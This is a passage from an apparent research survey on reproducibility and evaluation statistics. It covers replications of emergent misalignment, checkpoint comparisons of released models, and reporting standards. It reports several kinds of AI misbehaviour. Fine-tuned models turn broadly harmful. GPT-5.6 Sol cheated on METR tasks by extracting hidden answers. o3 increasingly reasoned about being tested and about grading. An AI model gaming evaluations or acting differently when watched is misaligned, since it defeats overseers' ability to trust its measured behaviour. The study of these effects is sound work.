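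Rewards for correct answers gave much more consistent results. All four runs from the checkpoint at the end of pretraining ended between 61.5% and 90.5%. Their average gain was 79.5 points, compared with 4.3 points for random rewards. This difference is far larger than the spread between seeds, but it depends on the base model, because an early pretraining checkpoint gained less than a point from either kind of reward.

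A model's starting accuracy is not enough to predict how much training will improve it. Two OLMo checkpoints that both began at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. The improvement also depends on the prompt. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens and ran 32 seeds with and without a standard instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Starting from 20.5%, the best run with the instruction ended at 68.5%, while accuracy without it always stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Gains from random rewards on one base model and one prompt format therefore give little reason to expect similar gains with other models or formats.

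### Linguistic conclusions after tuning

Researchers also train language models to study language, for example to find out which types of network learn a grammatical rule. Such studies often use a single hyperparameter configuration but draw conclusions about whole classes of model. *On the Effect of Hyperparameters in Language Modeling for Computational Linguistics* (Ning, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replicated three of these studies while varying the hyperparameters within a practical range. Modest changes altered some of the qualitative conclusions and could reverse the ranking of models. The original results may therefore partly reflect how well each model was tuned rather than what its design makes easy to learn.

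Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared the LSTM, a network type from the 1990s, with several designs that researchers had presented as improvements on it. After they carefully tuned every design, the LSTM performed best. They recommended that researchers report when a model performs well only within a narrow range of settings.

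These reversals are compatible with the small effect of learning rate and batch size in the sweep by O'Neill and colleagues. A hyperparameter can explain only a few percent of the variance in scores across very different datasets and still change a score on one dataset by more than the gap between two models. Its share of the variance is therefore not enough to tell whether it changes a ranking, because that depends on the size of the gap.

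## Replications of emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears in a language model after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. A model fine-tuned only to write insecure code may, for example, suggest self-harm when a user asks an everyday question. Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in January 2026. Other groups have since repeated the experiment with new data, base models and settings. Some parts of the finding have held up much better than others, so it helps to separate the questions of whether the effect exists, how large it is, how suddenly it begins, how easily more training reverses it, and whether anything inside the model indicates it.

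### The original experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on ordinary programming requests with answers that contained hidden security flaws. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset as 6,000 examples without comments or variable names that hint at security.

The main test consists of eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment with human values and on coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. The coherence rule is meant to exclude gibberish from a model damaged by training. A longer version adds 48 preregistered questions, and *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses all 56.

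Matched control models did not become broadly misaligned, so the central result is a difference between the effects of two kinds of training data. According to Kaczér and colleagues, the misalignment was clearest in large models such as GPT-4o and much weaker in smaller open models such as Qwen2.5-32B.

### New data and smaller adapters

Instead of insecure code, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. They found emergent misalignment in several model families, in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and in models fine-tuned with rank-1 LoRA adapters. Emergent misalignment therefore does not require code or many trainable weights.

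Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on four subjects, with harmful answers in one run and harmless answers in another. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to the original eight questions, each asked in three formats.

| Subject of training data | Before training | After harmless answers | After harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.1% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Law | 0.1% | 0.3% | 25.3% |
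| Medicine | 0.1% | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| Security | 0.1% | 0.1% | 26.3% |

Harmful answers produced more misalignment in all four subjects, but the difference was only 2.7 points for code, compared with 20 to 26 points for the other three. Each figure comes from a single run, so another seed could plausibly remove the difference for code but is unlikely to remove the others.

Some training data produce a low rate of misalignment without being malicious at all. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned one model on unusual aesthetic preferences and another on scatological ones. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% and 4.5% were misaligned, about as many as Kaczér and colleagues found after insecure code. (Dividing by all 1,200 answers, coherent or not, gives 4.5% and 3.9%, so even the choice of denominator matters at this level.)

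In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry answers that people had written on a question-and-answer site. Both the lowest-voted and the highest-voted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the lowest-voted caused more. A misalignment rate of a few percent is therefore weak evidence that harmful content in the training data caused it, unless a matched control has a much lower rate.

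### Base models, seeds and training methods

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared base models with a benchmark called EMERGE. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets with one recipe, then measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test prompts on the same subject as the training data, since bad medical advice from a model trained to give it isn't emergent. If a behaviour's rate is r before training and r′ afterwards, its shift is

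(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. Rises from 10% to 55% and from 60% to 80% both give a shift of 0.5. Deception started at rates of 46% to 70%, so modest increases produce large shifts.

The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.197 to 0.236 for four other Qwen and Gemma models, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Model size did not explain this order. Part of Ministral's shift may come from damage to its abilities, because its average score on three ability tests fell by 6.7 points.

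The result for Qwen3.8-27B might be due to the LoRA adapter. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers use ordinary attention, and the adapter did not modify the corresponding part of the other 48. Full fine-tuning would show whether the model itself is resistant to emergent misalignment or LoRA has less influence on this model.

The original insecure-code dataset, which made emergent misalignment famous, is one of the least reliable ways to reproduce it in open models. Averaged over the eight models, it gave a rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions. The learning rate was 0.00001, a tenth of what Kaczér and colleagues used, so the training may have been too weak for this dataset. However, the same settings produced a rate of 0.18 with incorrect financial advice.

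Domingues and colleagues ran every combination once, and their intervals cover only variation from the choice of test items. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) better shows how a new seed can change the result. It reports a statistically detectable effect in 7 of 23 combinations of model and seed. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect with both seeds. The other three detections came from three models that each showed it with only one seed. The effect may have been present but too small to detect in some runs, but a single run is still a poor basis for calling a model susceptible or immune. This fits the refusal experiments by Chang and colleagues, in which the post-training seed accounted for about a fifth of the variation in average failure rates.

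The training method also affects the rate. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, misaligned a teacher model and let it train a student on prompts unrelated to the teacher's own narrow training, a form of subliminal learning. They filtered harmful text out of the teacher's answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, which started at a misalignment rate of 6.7%, students reached

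- 57.6% when they imitated the teacher's answers
- 71.5% when they matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token
- 67.2% when they wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored the tokens.

Replacing the prompts with mathematics problems lowered all three rates to between 24% and 32%. The effect had the same direction across methods and prompts, but its size depended heavily on the prompts.

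### What a single rate leaves out

Two models with the same misalignment rate can behave quite differently. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates on the eight questions. In the median pair, the two models' shifts differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they were furthest apart, four times the difference that the choice of test items alone would produce. That behaviour was usually deception. The eight-question rate was still a good guide to the overall amount of change (rank correlation 0.84 with the average shift), but the rate and the average shift ranked 21% of dataset pairs in opposite orders.

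Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers again and found that changing the judge or its thresholds can also change the misalignment rate considerably. Whether the rate rises or falls after fine-tuning depends less on these choices. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), moving the alignment threshold anywhere between 50 and 90 changed the rates but not the overall pattern before and after fine-tuning, in four models and three tasks.

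### Why training finds the broad solution

Soligo and colleagues (2026) investigated why models trained to give bad medical advice usually become harmful in other areas too, though they could in principle learn only the bad advice. They found that the broad solution, being harmful across areas, requires smaller changes to the weights than the narrow solution of giving only bad medical advice, and is more stable. If training favours small changes, it will tend to reach the broad solution first.

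The narrow solution exists, and a KL penalty can push training towards it. When Kaczér and colleagues added one, misaligned answers to general questions fell by more than 90% for all four subjects, while harmful answers within the training subject fell by 31% to 62%. In medicine, the misaligned share of general answers fell from 19.8% to 1.6%, and the harmful share of medical answers fell from 52% to 36%. Soligo and colleagues found that a little further training without the penalty brings the broad misalignment back.

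Zhang and colleagues looked for a simpler way to reach the narrow solution by changing the learning-rate schedule. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several cosine and cyclic schedules, then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score, because that run would have learned the narrow task at least as well with less broad harm. The table shows the largest alignment advantage in any pair, in points on a 100-point scale, on questions about harmful topics.

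| Number of test questions | Largest advantage |
|---|---|
| 24 | 14.4 |
| 50 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 4.1 |
| 320 | 1.5 |

Most of the apparent advantage came from testing on too few questions. With 320 questions, lower training loss went with lower alignment scores (a correlation of 0.84), and the schedule made almost no further difference. This is decent evidence that the schedule matters little by itself, though only for one model, one dataset and LoRA training. The schedules also ended at similar losses, so the experiment covered a fairly small range of solutions.

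On the original eight questions in three formats, the largest advantage among many pairs was 16 points, even with 100 answers to each question. A typical difference is smaller, but a study that relies on those questions can easily mistake noise for an effect of training.

### Sudden onset and rapid reversal

Turner and colleagues described a sharp transition to misalignment during training. Other researchers reported that a small amount of good data could quickly reverse it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested both claims by training one model back and forth.

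They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe financial advice, then on the risky advice again. A second set of runs began and ended with the safe advice. They used LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. They tested checkpoints during training by sampling 50 answers to each of the eight questions and using GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers.

The basic effect replicated, with misalignment rising sharply when training on risky advice began. The model then recovered within about 40 safe examples and stayed aligned even when the risky advice returned. However, the researchers noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they repeated the experiment with safe answers of similar length to the risky ones, the realigned model could become misaligned again.

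Rao and colleagues conclude that rapid realignment largely disappears once lengths match. But in their detailed results, only the lasting protection clearly disappeared, and the length-matched models still went through cycles of misalignment and realignment. Length could matter because longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so 40 long examples provide more safe training than 40 short ones. It could also change the style of the model's answers, and therefore the judge's scores. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

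Broader evidence suggests that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. Askin and colleagues built 12 datasets from three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). They made a model misaligned by training it on one dataset, then trained it on safe answers from another. Most of the safe datasets brought the misalignment rate close to zero, whatever the original subject and task, and results from Llama, Qwen and OLMo models supported the main findings. An aligned teacher also restored alignment under all three of their training methods. Askin and colleagues suggest that reversal may be easier than misalignment because the models had already received extensive safety training. Repeating these runs with matched answer lengths, and then adding another round of harmful training, would show how long the recovery lasts.

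The evidence for sudden onset is weaker, partly because the usual measure, the share of answers with an alignment score below 30, can make a gradual change look abrupt. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 5 and their average falls steadily during training, that share is 2% when the average is 40, 16% at 35, 50% at 30 and 84% at 25. Most of the rise happens as the average falls from 35 to 25. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as the logarithm of the training loss fell, which suggests a more gradual process.

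To detect a transition without a judge, Turner and colleagues had tracked the direction in which the LoRA weights move. Their marker is the cosine similarity between v(t + 5) − v(t) and v(t − 5) − v(t), where v(t) is a weight vector at step t. It is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and +1 if they turn back completely, so a spike means a sharp turn. Rao and colleagues saw a spike around step 200 of the first risky phase, but it did not coincide with the rise in misalignment. In later phases, the marker had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

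That is good evidence against using the spike as a general alarm, though the evidence is weaker because the paper compares the spike from a rank-1 run with misalignment rates labelled as coming from a rank-32 run.

The rest of the study is also narrow. It uses one base model and mainly one subject, though the researchers mention similar trends with medical advice, and it reports no repeats with new seeds. At a misalignment rate of 30%, 400 independent answers would give a standard error of 2.3 points. But there are 50 answers to each question, and even a modest correlation of 0.2 between answers to the same question would raise the standard error to 7.5 points. The study therefore undermines the claim of a lasting cure and the use of one internal marker, but not the existence of emergent misalignment, since the researchers produced the effect themselves.

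### A shared direction inside the model

Another proposed marker concerns the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. Soligo and colleagues (2025) subtracted the average activations for aligned answers from the average for misaligned ones, which gave a direction along which the two kinds of answer differ. Models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had very similar directions, mostly with cosine similarities above 0.8, and removing the direction found in one model reduced misalignment in another.

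In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) searched for the parts of the network that produce this direction. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with that of the same heads in the original model.

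| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These heads contribute to the behaviour, and replacing them did not make the answers less coherent. But the rates come from only nine prompts, and a substantial share of misaligned answers remained. The researchers also estimated all three directions from the medical model's answers, which could make the models look more alike than they are.

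All three datasets consist of advice, and the shared direction seems to depend on that. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extracted directions from fine-tuned versions of OLMo-3.1-32B. The directions from the medical-advice and financial-advice models had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from the medical-advice and insecure-code models were almost unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction from it lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.3%. A monitor built on one fine-tuned model's direction could therefore miss misalignment that arises from a different kind of data, and removing that direction from another model could make that model more misaligned.

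### Similarity in the base model's representations

Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation and that the base model's activations predict where it will appear. Before any harmful training, they ran the base model on the training prompts and averaged the activations. They then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average, using

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

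A judge scored the harmfulness of the fine-tuned models' answers. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models before harmful training.

The correlation overstates how well distance predicts a single answer. Li and colleagues grouped the prompts into bins of up to 20 and correlated the averages, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the layer with the strongest result, but many other layers showed the same trend, so the correlation is not just a result of choosing that layer. The judge's scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.6.

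In this experiment, distance predicts which prompts get harmful answers. The experiment didn't test whether distance predicts the average rate of harmful answers in a new base model, so it doesn't explain the large differences between models in EMERGE.

The theory also predicts that the form of the training data matters, because advice resembles the test questions more than code does. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice and aesthetic preferences as programming tasks, and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions produced less misalignment in every model and dataset tested, with an average reduction of 52.5%. This may be why insecure code has a weak effect in many replications.

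Askin and colleagues reached a similar result using a different method. In their 12 datasets, misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject. For example, a model trained to give harmful tutoring in medicine was more likely to be harmful when tutoring in finance than when summarising medical text. They found the same pattern in a small model they pretrained on artificial data, where they could vary the similarity of tasks and subjects independently.

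A rival explanation is that harmful training gives the model an evil persona, which it then applies everywhere. Li and colleagues tested this by instructing four original models to behave maliciously. With this instruction, distance and the harmfulness of the models' answers were almost uncorrelated on average (−0.08), whereas the average correlation after fine-tuning on insecure code was −0.75. But results varied widely between models. In OLMo, the correlation was −0.66 with the malicious instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so for that model the test does not distinguish a persona from generalisation.

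Distance to the training data also fails to predict the effect of small changes in wording. Appending random tokens to the eight original questions left their meaning almost unchanged, but moved the average harmfulness score of a question by about 50 to 75 points. Distance had correlations of only −0.06 to −0.12 with these changes in score. Li and colleagues predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, by fitting a new direction to the harmfulness scores of the fine-tuned model. This method requires training the harmful model first, so it cannot forecast the changes from the base model alone.

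### Which parts of the finding have held up

| Sub-claim | Changes it has survived | Changes it has failed, or tests still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: narrow bad data can cause broad harmful behaviour | New subjects, several model families, rank-1 adapters, other judges and thresholds | Almost no effect in Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA; in many smaller tests, no detectable effect with one or both seeds |
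| Rate: how often answers are misaligned | Learning schedule at matched training loss, in one model and one dataset | Base model, dataset, format of the data, training method, test questions and judge all change it; few studies repeat seeds |
| Sudden onset: misalignment appears abruptly | An early, sharp rise in Qwen2.5-14B | Threshold scoring can create a jump; no repeated runs with a continuous score |
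| Ease of reversal: a little safe training restores alignment | Different subjects and tasks for the safe data, three training methods, several model families | Lasting protection disappeared when answer lengths matched |
| Internal marker: a shared direction in activations | Change of subject within advice data | Change from advice to code |
| Internal marker: a sharp turn in the adapter's weights | No independent confirmation in the replications above | Did not track behaviour in repeated training of Qwen2.5-14B |

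## What released models can and cannot show

Many groups could retest emergent misalignment because fine-tuning a small open model takes little compute. Hardly anyone can retrain a large commercial model, so outsiders usually see the result of only one training run for each released model.

### One training run per model

When two released models get different scores,

measured difference = effect of the recipes + chance difference between the runs + evaluation error

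The training recipes of released models usually differ in data, method and size at once, and comparing one pair of models can't separate these effects. The public reward models built on Llama and Gemma had the same problem because they differed in size as well as base model.

Testing on more prompts reduces only the evaluation error, not the chance difference between training runs, which can be large. In the refusal study by Chang and colleagues, the standard error for a single model is 3.44 points. At that level, the difference between two models has a standard error of √2 × 3.44 = 4.9 points, so two corpora that give the same result on average would produce models more than 9.5 points apart about 5% of the time. Nobody outside the developers knows whether commercial models vary as much.

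One run per size can also make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose a training run's chance of learning some skill rises steadily from 10% for the smallest model in a series to 90% for the largest. Each released model either has the skill or lacks it, so an outsider may see a sharp threshold at some size. In another set of runs, the threshold could appear at a different size.

These limits apply to claims about recipes, not about the released model itself. A hospital choosing a model needs to know that model's error rate, whatever a second training run would have produced. A large, suitable test can measure that rate, provided the developer doesn't replace the model with a newer checkpoint under the same name.

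### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a 32-step simulated exercise. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the earlier checkpoint finished the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the newer one finished it in 6 of 10.

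Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce such a gap. Nine of the 20 attempts succeeded. If the checkpoints were equally capable, all 167,960 ways of distributing nine successes among 20 attempts would be equally likely. The older checkpoint gets exactly three successes in 25,200 of them and fewer than three in another 5,860, which together make up 18.5% of the total. A gap at least as large in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.37.

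These counts alone therefore don't show whether the checkpoints differ. The 95% Wilson intervals for the two success rates are 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%. With three successes for the older checkpoint, the newer one would have needed nine out of ten to bring the p-value below 0.05. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, detecting the difference with 80% power would take at least 40 attempts per checkpoint.

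Other results make an improvement more plausible. The older checkpoint could not finish a second exercise, and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. If the older one also had ten attempts, the p-value is 0.21 for that exercise alone and about 0.07 for both exercises together. Comparing steps completed would use more information than counting finished attempts. The older checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps in the first exercise.

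OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the first exercise in 3 of 10 attempts. Comparing it with the newer Mythos checkpoint again gives a p-value of 0.37, so we can't rank the two companies' models from these counts. Even thousands of attempts would only compare fixed models on one exercise.

Trends across many released models give firmer evidence. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. At 4.7 months per doubling, task length grows about ninefold in 15 months, and chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain that much growth. The rate of growth is less certain than its direction, because AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025.

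### Large changes without any new training

Estimates for one fixed model can also vary enormously with the scoring rules. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR counts those attempts:

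| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the huge interval in the second row. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.)

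The statistical analysis matters too. METR models the probability that a model completes a task of length t as

P(success) = sigmoid(β × (log h − log t))

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, the fitting program also penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, most test tasks are shorter than h, and a shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting this mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

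The same analysis tried other reasonable choices on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours:

- Replacing the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes lowered the estimate to 9 hours, although the altered results were strictly better. Without those failures, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% sooner.
- Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a few AI research tasks on which the model did very well.
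- Correcting for errors in the estimated length of tasks lowered it by 25% to 40%, though METR considers this adjustment very uncertain.

Most of the alternatives stayed within the original confidence interval, which often extends a factor of two in either direction. METR computes that interval by resampling task groups, individual tasks and attempts, so it doesn't cover variation from retraining the model.

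The weights of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed the same throughout, so all of these changes come from measurement and analysis, not training. A published horizon can move by 20% or more for these reasons, but that does not show how retraining with a new seed would affect it.

### Survey answers and stable values

Survey-style tests of values raise a similar problem, because a model's answers can depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five released models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions from international surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the average answer by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is the standard deviation between the answers of people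 in different countries, so the effect of a trivial format change could be mistaken for a cultural difference.

Suppose a model picks the first of two options 70% of the time, whatever the options say. It will give liberal answers 70% of the time when the liberal option comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second. A researcher who tested one checkpoint with the first order and a later checkpoint with the second would report a 40-point change in political values, even if training had changed nothing. Testing both checkpoints with both orders would reveal the mistake. Liu and colleagues found that option order had a comparable effect on models they had trained on opinion questions.

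Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The original test forced the model to choose between saving people in two countries. Khan and colleagues still got an uneven ranking of 11 countries when they used a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

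The ranking therefore depends on the question format. The model may still have a weak preference that shows only when it is forced to choose, since training may have taught it to answer such questions neutrally whenever it can.

Repeating a question in one format would not expose this problem, because the answers could agree every time and still depend on the format. A multiverse analysis that tests every model in every format would show whether the difference between two models holds even when their scores change. If the models' order changes with the format, the test gives little basis for saying that their values differ.

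### What checkpoints add

Checkpoints from a single training run give outsiders better evidence about training. A later checkpoint continues from an earlier one, so the two share the base model, the seed and all the training up to the earlier one. Apart from evaluation error, any difference between them must come from the training in between.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes such a comparison, based on work by Apollo Research and OpenAI from September 2025. They tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. The share of responses in which the model wrote in its reasoning that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests and stayed at zero in ability tests.

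The rise matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. The rise does not seem to reflect a better ability to recognise tests, since the model did not become significantly more accurate over the same period at telling tests from real use when asked directly. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise well either. In one test, the reasoning stayed about the same length while the share of responses with "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario, rose steadily.

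Later training changed metagaming in different directions. The table compares a checkpoint from late in that stage with the released o3.

| Test | Late in the ability-focused stage | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions on which a high score has unwelcome consequences for the model | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Records that the model has an incentive to falsify | 54.9% | 2.7% |

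Someone who saw only the released model could conclude from the last test that o3 rarely reasons this way, without knowing that it had done so in more than half of its responses at an earlier stage. The model may now reason this way less often, or it may just have stopped writing such reasoning down, and OpenAI says it can't yet tell which.

The rise from 2% to 20.6% still comes from one training run, and more checkpoints from that run would not show how much results vary between runs. OpenAI also saw metagaming increase in more recent runs, which supports the direction of the change. But those runs involved newer models, so they give little indication of how much the increase would vary if o3 were trained again.

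Open models allow outsiders to make these comparisons. OLMo 3.1 has the same base model and post-training data as OLMo 3, and differs mainly in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Researchers at AISI and the company Goodfire found that OLMo 3.1 mentioned being in a test roughly twice as often as OLMo 3. To find the source of the increase, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, tested checkpoints from every training stage on 444 harmful or adversarial prompts, with eight responses to each.

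Such remarks appeared in about 1% of the reasoning at the end of pretraining. They became much more common in supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply after DPO and rose by about half during reinforcement learning. The data explain the first rise well, because 21% of the example responses to a set of safety prompts contained such remarks.

The fall after DPO is harder to explain. For the same prompts, the remarks appeared in 8% of the preferred responses and 1.6% of the rejected ones, so training on the difference should, if anything, have made them more common. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model learned from the many preferred responses without such remarks. But they had only one DPO checkpoint and could not rule out that style or a small part of the data caused the fall.

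Counting remarks also misses any awareness that a model doesn't express. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on documents about how evaluations are designed made models score as safer, though their reasoning never mentioned a test.

Checkpoints can also show that training affects some abilities and not others. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how well OLMo 3 distinguishes sound from unsound evidence at four points in post-training.

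| Stage | Coherent or incoherent method | Genuine or fabricated statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| DPO | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning, OLMo 3.0 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning, OLMo 3.1 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

The paper calls the improvement in the first measure monotonic, but the score fell after DPO. The second measure stayed close to zero throughout. With about 7,680 trials per stage, sampling error is small, and the difference between the two measures is clear for this sequence of checkpoints. It is unknown whether the dip after DPO would recur with a new seed.

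Developers could answer such questions for their own models, but their published documents tend to compare checkpoints instead of repeated runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers a wide range of safety evaluations. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's description of a check for deliberate underperformance, which used two partially trained snapshots "from the Claude Opus 4.6 training run" and the final one. Those snapshots can show how behaviour changed during that run, but not how it would differ in another. No developer appears to have published a 2026 system card that compares complete training runs of a frontier model under one recipe.

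## How uncertain results are reported

Few developers publish comparisons of complete training runs, and the main reporting standards do not require them to. The standards mostly cover how to test a finished model, so a result can meet them and still come from a single training run.

### What reporting standards require

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist with every paper, and one item concerns error bars. Under the guidelines, authors should state which source of variability the error bars capture, such as the initial weights or the split between training and test data, how they calculated the bars, and whether each shows a standard deviation or a standard error. With five runs, a standard error is less than half the size of a standard deviation, so readers can't interpret an unlabelled bar.

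A reader can therefore tell whether an error bar covers training variance, but authors don't have to measure that variance. An error bar may cover only the choice of test questions if the authors say so. Authors may also report no error bars, and NeurIPS accepts "too computationally expensive" as a reason. That is a reasonable excuse for not repeating training, but the exemption also covers sampling error, which researchers can usually estimate from answers they already have.

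NeurIPS (2021) took some of the wording of its checklist from an earlier reproducibility checklist. A version of that earlier document, Pineau's *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist*, is more specific about training and has an item for reporting the exact number of training and evaluation runs. ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, for a 2021 language-research conference, has the same item for results that involve several experiments. Neither item sets a minimum, so an author could satisfy it by reporting one run.

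Developers of large models usually publish their own reports instead of conference papers. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for how these reports present benchmark tests of whether a model could help people misuse chemical or biological agents. Every result needs a measure of uncertainty, such as a 95% confidence interval, and full credit also requires reporting the number of evaluation runs. None of the criteria concerns training a model more than once.

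The STREAM standard includes an invented example of good reporting, in which a model averages 47.3% over ten runs of the full test, with an interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The standard deviation is 8.2 points, and 1.96 × 8.2/√10 = 5.1, which is close to the interval's half-width of 5.2, so the interval reflects the variation between the ten runs. All ten use the same trained model, so the interval leaves out training variance. This matters if a developer retrains the model and relies on the old result, though STREAM requires developers to name the exact version they tested.

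The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed evaluation statistics in two documents in 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft as voluntary practices for three stages of testing: choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

The other document is NIST AI 800-3, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. They use generalised linear mixed models, which can separate a model's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, such a model is

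log-odds that model m answers question i correctly = ability of m − difficulty of i

Keller and colleagues treat question difficulties as random draws from a larger pool of possible questions, so the uncertainty in a model's estimated ability can include uncertainty from the choice of questions. They also use this approach to divide the variation in results among its sources.

NIST's *New Report* aims to improve the statistical validity of benchmark evaluations, which is a question about testing. The analysis covered 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, according to Future Ethics' summary of the report, *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*. With only one training run per released model, such data cannot show how much results vary between training runs of the same recipe, although the statistical method could handle repeated runs.

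| Standard | What it covers | Repeated testing | Repeated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Error bars and their source, or a reason for having none | Optional | Optional |
| Pineau's checklist | Exact number of training and evaluation runs | Number only | Number only |
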